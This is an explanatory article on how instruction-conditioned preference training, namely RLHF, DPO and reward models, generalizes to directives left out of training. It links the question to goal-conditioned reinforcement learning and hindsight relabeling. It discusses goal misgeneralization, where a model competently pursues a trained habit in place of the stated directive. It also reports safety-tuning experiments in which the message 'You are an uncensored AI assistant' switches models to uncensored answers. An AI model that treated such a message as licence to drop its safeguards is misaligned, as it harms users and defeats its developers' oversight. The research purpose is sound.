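# Generalization to novel instructions in instruction-conditioned preference training

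## What it means to train on some directives and test on others

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. In much of this later training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this type.

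The better answer to a request often depends on context the request leaves out. A doctor and a patient may ask the same medical question and need different replies. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the disagreement in preference data to this missing context. Human annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and in many cases a fact about the person asking would reverse the preference.

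One remedy is to write the missing standard into the model's input. A directive is a written instruction, principle or system message about how to respond, while a task is what the model must respond to. "Explain how vaccines work" is a task and "be brief" is a directive. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction when it calls system messages, the text that precedes a user's request, "meta-instructions". Some requests contain both, such as "explain how vaccines work in 300 words or less", and the researcher has to separate them by hand.

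Directive-conditioned preference training uses comparisons in which the preferred answer depends on the directive. Nobody can collect comparisons for every possible directive, so much of the method's value depends on how well it works with directives absent from training. Testing this requires holding some directives out of training, but many experiments hold out only tasks. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned five models on 900 comparisons built from four writing rubrics at three target levels. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of answers in the intended band rose from 0.60 to 0.83. The test used the same system messages as training, so the result is evidence of control only through familiar directives.

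### The preference model and three ways to train on it

Write $d$ for the directive, $x$ for the task and $y$ for an answer. A function $r(d,x,y)$ gives each answer a score, and the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid d, x) = \sigma\big(r(d,x,y_1) - r(d,x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, with the directive added to the input. A developer fits $r$, called the reward model, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(d,x,y_w) - r(d,x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one.

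Only the difference between two answers' scores matters here. Split the score into three parts, $r = a(d,x) + b(x,y) + c(d,x,y)$. The part $a$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. The part $b$ is general quality, which counts equally under every directive. A directive can therefore change the ranking of answers only through $c$, and a model with $c = 0$ everywhere will rank answers the same way under every directive.

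In the reinforcement learning version, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before this stage. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best policy for this objective has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the preference model removes the need for a separate reward model. With the directive in the context, the resulting loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

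$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid d,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid d,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid d,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid d,x)}\right)\right].$$

Each ratio measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

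Supervised training raises the probability of the good answer, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid d,x)$, and doesn't use the losing one, so nothing directly lowers the probability of an answer that would have suited a different directive. DPO does lower it, but only for pairs already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning can use directives for which no comparisons exist, provided that the reward model scores answers to them sensibly. Both the reward model and the language model then have to generalize to the novel directive. Lee and colleagues trained a supervised model, a DPO model and a reward model from one dataset. In their comparison pairs, the losing answer was written for a different system message on the same task.

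### One contrast pair

A model given the task "Why is the sky blue?" could answer with one sentence saying that air scatters blue light more than red, or with three paragraphs on wavelengths, the human eye and sunsets. The short answer is better under the directive "be brief", and the long one is better under "be thorough". Two answers judged under two directives with opposite results make a contrast pair.

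Let $\Delta$ be the score of the short answer minus the score of the long one. A model that ignores the directive has the same $\Delta$ in both cases, so its total loss on the contrast pair is

$$\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \log(1+e^{\Delta}).$$

A model that ignores the directive minimizes its loss at $\Delta = 0$, where the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison, the same as for a coin flip. A model that uses the directive can have $\Delta = 3$ under "be brief" and $\Delta = -3$ under "be thorough", which lowers the loss to about 0.05 per comparison. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a score that depends on $d$.

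Suppose every pair in the dataset has the same winner under all directives and appears equally often under each. If a reward model uses the directive, averaging its scores over the training directives gives a model that ignores $d$ and has a loss at least as low. The new model's lead for the winner is the average of the old leads, and because $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is convex, the loss at the average lead is never higher than the average loss. For example, leads of 1 and 3 give an average loss of 0.18, while a lead of 2 in both cases gives 0.13. Using the directive therefore gives no advantage on the training comparisons. The same argument holds for DPO, but its scores are changes relative to the reference model, so the language model may keep some of its earlier sensitivity to directives while training shifts its preferences in the same direction under all of them.

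That push can override the earlier sensitivity. Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, paired unrestricted answers with safety-revised ones and trained two open models in two ways. In the first, every pair appeared under a system message asking for a harmless assistant, and the revised answer was always preferred. In the second, each pair also appeared under the message "You are an uncensored AI assistant", with the preference reversed. Gallego then tested all the models with the uncensored message. Before training, the two models gave answers that matched the message in 85% and 65% of cases. Training under one directive cut this to 12% and 0%, while training on contrast pairs raised it to 100% and 96%. Because the second training set included both messages, these results are evidence about the effect of contrast pairs, not about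 generalization to new directives.

Tests can also lack contrast. Pitis and colleagues compared how well GPT-4 Turbo predicted preferences with and without the stated criterion. On Preference Bench, an existing dataset in which the criterion seldom changes the winner, accuracy was 85.4% without it and 86.0% with it, so a model can score high on this kind of test while ignoring the criterion. In their own dataset, every pair has a second criterion that reverses the verdict, and accuracy rose from 50.2% without the criterion to 90.1% with it. In one pair, both essays defend pineapple on pizza, one on nutrition and history and the other on economics, and which is better depends on what the essay is for.

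Something similar happens with images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 comparisons to train a model that answers questions about pictures, then repeated the training with all the pictures removed. The two models scored about the same on a benchmark that tests for invented details. Wang and colleagues call this unconditional preference, and their remedy includes training on pairs in which only the picture differs. They suggest that DPO may neglect other parts of the input in the same way. A directive is an obvious candidate because it is only a few words beside a long task and two long answers.

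Developers can often make contrast pairs from ordinary data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds word limits to existing comparisons. If the preferred answer is the longer one, a limit between the two lengths reverses the preference, while a limit that both answers meet does not change it. After DPO on a mix of original and modified pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model broke the limit in 7.1% of test cases, compared with 65.8% after DPO on the original pairs.

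Contrast pairs rule out a model that ignores the directive, but they don't determine what in the directive the model responds to. A model could respond to the meaning of "be brief", or merely to the presence of the word "brief". Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different results for "keep it short". Which rule the model learns depends on its existing knowledge of language, the details of the training procedure, and the coverage of the training directives, meaning how fully they span the parts, values and combinations that come up in use.

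### Goals and hindsight relabeling

Researchers who train robots and other agents faced this problem earlier, with goals instead of directives. In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning adds a goal $g$, which stays fixed during each attempt, or episode. The reward $r(s,a,g)$ and the policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ both depend on this goal. The policy is trained to maximize the expected total reward over goals drawn from some distribution. A user can then give the policy a goal it was not trained on.

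An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, so almost every episode earns the same reward and the agent learns nothing from it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, the start and the target are random strings, and every step earns $-1$ until the string matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, and an agent acting at random will in practice only receive $-1$.

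Their solution is to ask what the failed episode did achieve. Suppose that $n = 3$, the string starts at 000 and the target is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, so the string goes to 100, 110 and finally 010. Measured against 111, all three steps earn $-1$. Measured against 010, the last step earns 0, because it arrived at the target. Nothing about the episode has changed except the goal on the label, and the agent now has an example of success. The full algorithm, hindsight relabeling, repeats five steps:

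1. Draw a goal and a starting state, and run the current policy.
2. Store each step of the episode together with the original goal and its reward.
3. Choose one or more goals that the episode actually reached. The simplest choice is the final state.
4. Store each step again with the new goal, and recompute the reward.
5. Train the policy on a random sample of the stored steps, old labels and new.

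A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. At 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ possible targets, so practically every target in a test is new to the agent. This is a mild form of generalization to unseen goals, since the new targets come from the same uniform distribution as the training targets.

Relabeling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. Flipping the second bit of 100 gives 110 whatever the agent's goal was. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. It should also learn values rather than copy the episode. In the example, the third flip undid the first, and imitating the relabeled episode would repeat that wasted effort. When outcomes involve chance, relabeling can also introduce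 hindsight bias, making a lucky action look like a reliable one.

### Where directives differ from goals

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out how goal-conditioned reinforcement learning corresponds to language modeling, and bases a relabeling method on it. The directive is the goal, the task and the text written so far are the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and the reward is a score for how well the text meets the directive. A directive-conditioned language model is then a goal-conditioned policy, and training on some directives and testing on others is the familiar problem of generalizing to unseen goals.

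The correspondence is good for the policy and much weaker for the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that every goal comes with an exact yes-or-no test of whether a state satisfies it. In their robot experiments, the test was whether an object lay within a fixed distance of a target point. A program can test a word limit just as exactly by counting words, but somebody has to judge whether a response follows "Be thorough". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that reasonable annotators may differ on them. When a model scores badly on a novel directive of this sort, the low score may be partly due to the judge.

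Positions in space also have a natural distance, so we can say that a test goal lies 10 centimetres outside the training area. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it difficult to define a meaningful distance between statements in language, which made it difficult to give an agent partial credit. Word overlap is an unreliable measure, since "be brief" shares a word with its opposite, "be thorough", but none with "keep it short", which means nearly the same thing. There is no agreed unit for how far a novel directive lies from the training set, so claims that a model generalizes "far" deserve some suspicion.

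Hindsight relabeling also needs a way to get from an outcome to a goal that the outcome satisfies. This is trivial for bit strings, because the final string is itself the goal, but it is a research problem for language. *HIGhER* (2019) has the agent learn the mapping from its own successes, because the original method would otherwise require an expert to describe each failed episode in words. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) adds that a single outcome fits several instructions, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write the new labels, but the ambiguity remains. For example, a forty-word answer in plain English satisfies "be brief", "avoid jargon" and "use at most fifty words", and the choice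 of label determines which of these instructions the model learns to follow from that answer.

The language model also has an advantage over the bit-flipping agent, which begins with no knowledge of goals. Before its first preference comparison, the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including many instructions. "Novel" therefore means absent from the preference training, and a novel directive may still be familiar from the earlier text.

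### Five kinds of novelty

Without a distance, it helps to sort novel directives by the way in which they depart from the training set.

| Kind of novelty | Present in training | Novel directive |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Be brief" | "Keep it short" |
| New value | "Use at most 100 words", "Use at most 200 words" | "Use at most 15 words" |
| New combination | "Be brief" and "Write for a child", always separately | "Be brief and write for a child" |
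| New kind | Directives about length and tone | "Cite a source for every claim" |
| Reversal of a trained habit | Directives under which the polite answer always wins | "Be rude" |

Rewording a directive is a meaningful test because models sometimes fail it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines a reward model as unstable on a comparison if some change that preserves the meaning of the text reverses which response the model prefers. The word-limit experiment used one fixed template throughout and left user phrasings such as "Keep the response under 100 words" for later work.

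To test new values, the researchers shrank the test limits in stages to a tenth of their original size. Most training limits were between 50 and 300 words, while nearly all the shrunken test limits were below 50. The model trained with word limits still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary DPO model broke almost all. Limits under 50 words did occur in training, though rarely, so this range was not entirely new to the model.

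Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of familiar parts. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, as the system messages of Lee and colleagues illustrate. Each message combines values from four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness). For example, one message may ask a programming tutor to assume basic knowledge, offer several solutions and respect code ethics. The dataset has about 197,000 such messages, and Lee and colleagues tested on 921 prompts with unseen messages. An unseen message may contain new wording and new values as well as a new combination, and a single overall score cannot separate their effects.

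Some directives are hard to classify as either a new kind or a reversal. One example is "write at least 100 words", which the word-limit study also left untested. It concerns length, like the training directives, but every training directive that mentioned a number penalized answers for exceeding that number.

Reversal deserves its own row because it presents a different obstacle: the model may understand the directive but have a strong trained tendency against it. *Omni-Reward* (2025) measured this in models acting as judges. It first recorded which answer each model preferred with no criterion, then separated the cases where the stated criterion agreed with that preference from those where it conflicted. Accuracy was lower in the conflicting cases, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but the design of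 the comparison is still useful because an average over both groups would have hidden the gap.

### Failing a directive and following something else

Suppose a model receives the directive "use at most 15 words" and breaks it. Its answer might be 19 words long, clipped and slightly garbled, or 200 words long, clear, accurate and well organized. The first answer shows a failure of ability, because the model was evidently shortening its answer but missed the limit. In the second, the model competently did what earlier training had rewarded instead of following the directive. Researchers who study agents call this second pattern goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

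The two failures call for different remedies. More practice with short answers may help the model that wrote 19 words. The other model may already be able to write 15 and need contrast pairs in which the word limit determines which answer is preferred. A fluent answer to the wrong directive is also harder to spot than a garbled answer, because it can pass for a good one.

Gallego's safety experiment is a clear case of competent substitution. The evaluation classified each response as safe or uncensored, so a score of 12% under the uncensored message means that 88% of the responses were safe, the behaviour that training had rewarded. The model was capable of giving uncensored responses, since it had done so in 85% of cases before the training.

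Success can mislead in the same way. The word-limit study included a version of DPO with a general penalty on long answers. At its stronger setting, the penalty cut violations on the Llama 2 model from 65.8% to 45.0%, because the average answer shrank from 216 words to 178. But as the limits tightened, violations rose about as much as they did under ordinary DPO. The model wrote shorter answers without responding to the number in the directive. Testers can detect this by varying the directive while keeping the task fixed, or by scoring each answer under several directives, including those from training. If an answer scores poorly under the directive it was given and well under a different one, this suggests that the model is following something else.

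## What theory predicts about goals outside the training set

An experiment with new directives gives results only for those directives. To predict what a model will do with others, we need an argument that connects performance inside the training set to performance outside it. Researchers in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning have produced several such arguments. Almost all of them concern agents that move through an environment, so it matters which assumptions still hold when the agent is a language model and the goal is a directive.

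### A bound on performance with new goals

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each episode begins with a starting state and a goal. These pairs come from a distribution $S$ in training and a different distribution $T$ in testing. The agent's score is its return, the sum of all rewards in an episode, with a reward $t$ steps into the episode multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

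Their Theorem 3.1 limits how far the learned policy $\pi$ can fall short of an expert policy $\pi_E$ on the test pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat{\varepsilon}^{S}(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi) + \varepsilon^{S}(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi_E) + d_1(T,S) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}\,\right],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. The fraction in front is large when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because one wrong action can then spoil many later rewards.

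The true expert policy is unavailable, so the agent imitates a stand-in, $\hat{\pi}_E$, which is usually the recorded behaviour with more weight on actions that worked out well. The imitation loss, $\hat{\varepsilon}^{S}(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi)$, is the average difference between the learned policy $\pi$ and this stand-in on training pairs. It ranges from 0 if the two act identically to 1 if they have no actions in common.

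The gap to the expert, $\varepsilon^{S}(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi_E)$, measures how good the examples were. Even an agent that copies the examples perfectly will reproduce their flaws. In preference training, the closest equivalent to poor examples is a dataset in which annotators often picked the worse answer.

The distribution shift, $d_1(T,S)$, measures how much the test pairs differ from the training pairs. It is twice the largest difference between the two distributions in the total probability of any set of pairs, so its maximum is 2. If "be brief" appears in 70% of training cases and 30% of test cases, with "be thorough" making up the rest, the shift is 0.8.

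The last term depends on the sample size $m$ and on $|\Pi|$, the number of policies the agent could have learned. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.03 for 10,000 examples and 0.003 for a million. Yang and colleagues say hindsight relabeling shrinks this term because it turns each episode into several examples. Their claim is somewhat generous, because the standard result behind the term assumes independent examples, and labels on the same episode aren't independent.

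More data therefore shrinks the last term but does not by itself reduce the shift. The proof also assumes that the right action for a given state and goal is the same in training and in testing. For directives, this means that "be brief" can't call for 50 words in the training data and 200 in use.

### The case for a balanced training set

A developer rarely knows which directives users will write, so nobody can compute the shift in advance. Yang and colleagues look instead for the training distribution with the smallest worst-case shift. They allow any test distribution whose density stays below a cap $C$ on every pair. The cap must be above $1/|\mathcal{X}|$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the size of the space of pairs, and it prevents the test from concentrating on a handful of them. By their Theorem 3.2, the uniform distribution does best. Its worst-case shift is

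$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{C\,|\mathcal{X}|}\right),$$

and any training distribution that gives some region less than its uniform share has a larger one.

Suppose there are 100 directives and none can make up more than 10% of the test, so the test must use at least ten. Under uniform training, any ten directives make up 10% of the training set, so the shift is at most 1.8. If the ten rarest directives instead make up 1% of the training set, a test on those ten has a shift of 1.98.

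The practical advice is to give rare pairs more weight in training. This can even out a lopsided training set, but it can't add a directive that never occurs in it. The theorem also treats coverage only as frequency, whereas experiments with small models vary the number of directives and their combinations as well.

### What the bound gives for an unseen directive

Yang and colleagues don't discuss language, and this calculation is not in their paper. Suppose we train a model on many directives and test it only on a new one, "cite a source for every claim". Every test pair contains the new directive and no training pair does, so the two distributions have disjoint supports. The shift is therefore 2, even if every task in the test is familiar.

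With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the fraction in front of the bracket is $2/0.1^2 = 200$, so the shift contributes 400 to the bound. The largest possible return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so no policy can fall short of the expert by more than 10, and a bound of 400 rules nothing out.

The bound stops being useful well before every test case is new. If a share $q$ of test cases use the unseen directive and the rest match the training set, the shift contributes $400q$, which reaches 10 when $q$ is 2.5%. Changing the discount doesn't help. If we treat a whole answer as one action with one reward, $\gamma = 0$ and the shift contributes 4, while the largest possible return is 1.

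The bound does not show whether the model will fail on an unseen directive, because its measure of shift depends only on whether two directives are identical. For a model trained on "be brief", the shift is 2 for both "keep it short" and "be rude". Any prediction about an unseen directive must therefore rest on how the right answers under different directives are related.

### Structure that goals can share

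Yang and colleagues use a simple example in which the shared structure is obvious. An agent moves around a plane toward a goal given as coordinates, and the training goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle. The best policy subtracts the agent's position from the goal and moves in that direction. An agent that has learned this subtraction can reach goals anywhere on the plane, while one that has memorized a route to each training goal may do equally well in training but fail on the lower half. The bound is the same for both agents, which is one reason to look at the accompanying robot experiments.

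Other researchers assume a particular structure and work out how it affects generalization. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers and Ji (2025) argue that an agent trained on nearby goals can also reach distant ones if its policy has planning invariance, meaning that it chooses the same actions for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the route. They prove that such generalization is possible under some assumptions. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds rotational symmetry into the agent, so that rotating the scene also rotates the action. This helped with goals outside the quadrant used in training, although performance still dropped there.

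Some directives have this kind of structure. "Use at most $N$ words" calls for comparing a word count with $N$, and the same comparison works for every value of $N$. Most directives have no such formula. "Keep it short" and "be brief" are related by their meaning, which the model learned in its earlier training on text. If the model represents the two phrases in nearly the same way, the layers that use that representation receive nearly the same input from the new directive as from the one seen in training. The bound has no term for this effect of earlier training, although it's probably the most important source of generalization for language models.

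Knowledge of the environment is another thing that goals can share. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their proof extracts this knowledge by giving the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice reveals which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and the answers together give an estimate of the probability $P$ that an action leads to a particular next state. For an agent that handles goals of up to $n$ steps with a failure rate of at most $f$ relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

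$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

For an optimal agent with $P = 0.5$ and goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that knows how its environment responds could, in principle, use that knowledge to pursue a goal it has never had before. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't.

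This result is less useful for directives about text. When a language model chooses a token, the environment only appends it, so the model has very little to learn about how the environment responds. The uncertainty is about which answers satisfy the new directive. Richens and colleagues also prove that their result fails for goals about immediate outcomes, since even a perfect policy for such goals contains no information about the environment's transition probabilities.

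Shared structure can also cause the model to generalize incorrectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that when several rules fit the training directives, the training objective partly determines which one a reward-maximizing policy learns.

### When relabeled successes were luck

Hindsight relabeling can widen coverage by producing examples for goals that the agent never set out to reach. But it labels each episode by its outcome, so if outcomes depend partly on chance, the examples for a goal will overrepresent episodes that reached it by luck.

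Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove when this does and doesn't matter. If the environment is deterministic (the state and action fully determine the next state) and the agent can reach every target from every starting point, relabeling is unbiased. This means the correct action values are a fixed point of learning, so once the estimates are correct, the relabeled data don't on average pull them away.

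Blier and Ollivier's counterexample for random environments adds one action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, this action reaches any given goal 1% of the time. But relabeling sets each episode's goal to the state where the agent landed, so the action appears to have worked every time. They prove that the agent overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiment it learned to always choose the action.

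In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) describe hindsight bias as a survivorship bias. In their example, a robot can take a long safe route or a short one with a 75% chance of stopping it for good. When the robot breaks down, the episode is relabeled with the place it stopped as the goal, so it never counts as a failed attempt to reach the far end. The robot learned to prefer the short route, which the researchers compare to running red lights.

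A smaller case shows the size of the effect. Suppose reaching a goal depends on a single choice, and the recorded episodes contain far more risky attempts than safe ones.

| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 90% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 9 | 9 |
| Share of the successful episodes | 50% | 50% |

An agent that imitates the successful episodes picks each action half the time and succeeds in $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 50\%$ of cases. This is better than the 18% in the recorded data but much worse than the 90% it could get by always choosing the safe action. The risky action makes up half of the successful episodes only because the agent tried it so often.

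Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the general formula. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the share of attempts that used action $a$, $Q(a)$ is that action's success rate and $V$ is the overall success rate, then imitating successes gives the new policy

$$\pi_+(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{V}.$$

For the risky action this is $0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5$. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that the gain depends on how much the success rates of the available actions vary. The gain is tiny when these rates are nearly equal. For example, with two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

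Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that if the agent repeatedly gathers new episodes with its updated policy and imitates the successes, it converges to the best policy available among the actions it tried at the start. An action that the initial policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. In the example above, each round multiplies the odds of the safe action by nine, so the success rate goes from 18% to 50%, then 82%, then 89%. The 50% figure is the result of a single round on a fixed dataset, which is how many developers use relabeled data.

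Mixing attempts at different goals can do more harm. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that imitating relabeled episodes doesn't necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Suppose the agent always chooses the safe action when told to reach this goal and the risky one when told to reach another. If it attempts both goals equally often, the episodes that end at the first goal include a tenth in which it took the risky action. Imitating those episodes lowers the success rate at that goal from 90% to 82%. This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which compares the new policy with the average behaviour in the data, because that average reached the goal only 50% of the time.

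### Correcting the bias

The correction by Schramm and colleagues applies to agents that learn values rather than copy episodes. It uses importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating an average from a skewed sample by giving less weight to the cases that the sample contains too often. They work out how skewed relabeled data are. The relabeled sample contains a given outcome too often by a factor of

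$$\frac{\text{chance of the goal after that outcome}}{\text{chance of the goal before the outcome was known}}.$$

The risky action has a 10% chance of success beforehand, but success is certain after a lucky outcome, so lucky outcomes are ten times too common. Dividing by this factor isn't enough, because the relabeled episodes for this goal contain no unlucky outcomes to reweight. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in some goals chosen at random, regardless of the outcome.

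Suppose half of the examples for the risky action come from relabeling and half from random goals. Lucky outcomes make up 100% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 55% of the whole. Their formula gives each lucky outcome a weight of $0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$ and each unlucky outcome a weight of 2. The weighted shares are then $0.55 \times 0.18 \approx 10\%$ and $0.45 \times 2 = 90\%$, which are the true odds, so the agent can learn that the risky action usually fails.

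The method requires the agent to estimate how likely each goal is from each state, using a second network output. Very large weights also make learning unstable, so Schramm and colleagues cap them, which introduces a little bias.

### Which directives involve luck

Russo points out that a language model's environment is deterministic. Whether an answer stays within 50 words, for example, depends only on its text. The model may have written a short answer by chance, but the same words will always be within the limit.

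For such directives, imitating relabeled successes works much better than in the table above. A model that imitates them exactly writes each successful answer as often as it appears among the successes and never writes an unsuccessful one, so its success rate is 100%. Real training only approximates exact imitation, and the model must first have written some successful answers, but neither limit comes from hindsight bias.

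Directives about consequences are different because the model's output only partly determines whether they are met. For example, whether an email gets a reply also depends on who reads it and their mood that day. Suppose a model writes nine pushy emails for every polite one, and pushy emails get a reply 10% of the time while polite ones get a reply 90% of the time. If the emails that got replies are relabeled with the directive "Write an email that gets a reply", a model that learns to match them exactly will be pushy half the time. "Persuade the reader" and "resolve the customer's complaint" have the same problem, as do directives to agents that use websites or other software that doesn't always respond in the same way.

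*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a version of Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The agent can play carefully and be certain of winning, or it can stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope that the opponent fails to block them, which rarely happens. The quick wins in the data come from this gamble, so an agent that imitates them under the instruction "win quickly" learns to rely on an opponent's mistake.

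"Be thorough" falls somewhere in between, because the verdict depends on the judge as well as the text. A mediocre answer scored by a lenient judge looks the same in the data as a good one. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers may not solve this. In a simulation by Russo, raising the threshold for success helped at first, because it separated one reliably good option from 99 mediocre ones. Past a certain point, a higher threshold favored options with erratic scores that were occasionally very high, and performance fell below the original policy's.

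### Goals that no single episode achieved

Relabeling is also limited because it can only label an episode with a goal that the episode achieved. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 brief answers, all of them technical, and 10,000 answers written for children, all of them long. Relabeling yields plenty of examples for "be brief" and for "write for a child", but none for "be brief and write for a child", because no answer did both. Adding more answers from the same two sources would not produce any.

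Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, analyse the equivalent problem for agents. They study stitching, or combining pieces of different episodes to solve a task that no single episode solved. In their example, some episodes go from state 2 to state 3 and others from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. A method that imitates relabeled episodes is therefore never trained on state 2 paired with goal 4. A policy that blends all the recorded behaviour, however, will sometimes go from 2 to 3 and on to 4. They use this example to prove that the state-goal pairs in training can be distributed differently from those the blended policy would produce, even with infinite data. Guarantees for supervised learning may therefore not apply to the blended policy's pairs, because they cover only the training distribution.

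With temporal difference (TD) learning, an agent can learn to reach a goal even if no single training episode covers the whole route. TD learning estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. For example, the agent first learns that goal 4 is reachable from state 3, and then that state 2 is promising because it leads to state 3.

Ghugare and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the simplicity of imitation. Suppose one traveller goes from an airport to a taxi stand, and another goes from the same taxi stand to a museum. The first traveller's opening steps also lead toward the museum, so we can add them to the data with "museum" as the goal. In general, the method finds a state in any episode that is close to a training example's goal. It then replaces that goal with a later state from that episode and keeps the action the same. They prove that, if nearby states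 behave similarly, this produces approximately the goals that switching episodes once would reach.

Two imitation methods struggled on mazes in which each training episode stayed within one region and the test required crossing between regions. This test needed new datasets because most of the supposedly unseen pairs in the usual benchmark were present in the training data. The altered goals improved each method on five of six tasks. Ten times more data made little difference to the one method it was tested on, and extra layers didn't make much difference either.

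Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, note that the remedy covers only one switch between episodes and needs a good measure of distance between states. They instead train a second model to generate states the agent might reach later. Part of this model's training target is its own prediction from a random later state in the same episode, whereas ordinary TD learning uses the next state. This lets it generate states several switches away. Using these imagined states as extra goals raised average success from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks and from 13% to 52% on object-handling tasks.

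The theoretical argument does not rule out stitching by imitation; it shows only that stitching is not guaranteed. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes on a grid and compared TD learning with Monte Carlo methods, which learn only from the outcomes of complete episodes. In one setting, the agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonal quarter. The TD agent did this almost perfectly with one box but failed completely with four, often because it reached arrangements that had never come up in training. In another setting, some boxes started in place during training but none did in the test, so the agents could solve the test without leaving familiar arrangements. Most of the Monte Carlo agents also did well in this setting,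 and larger networks narrowed their gap with TD further.

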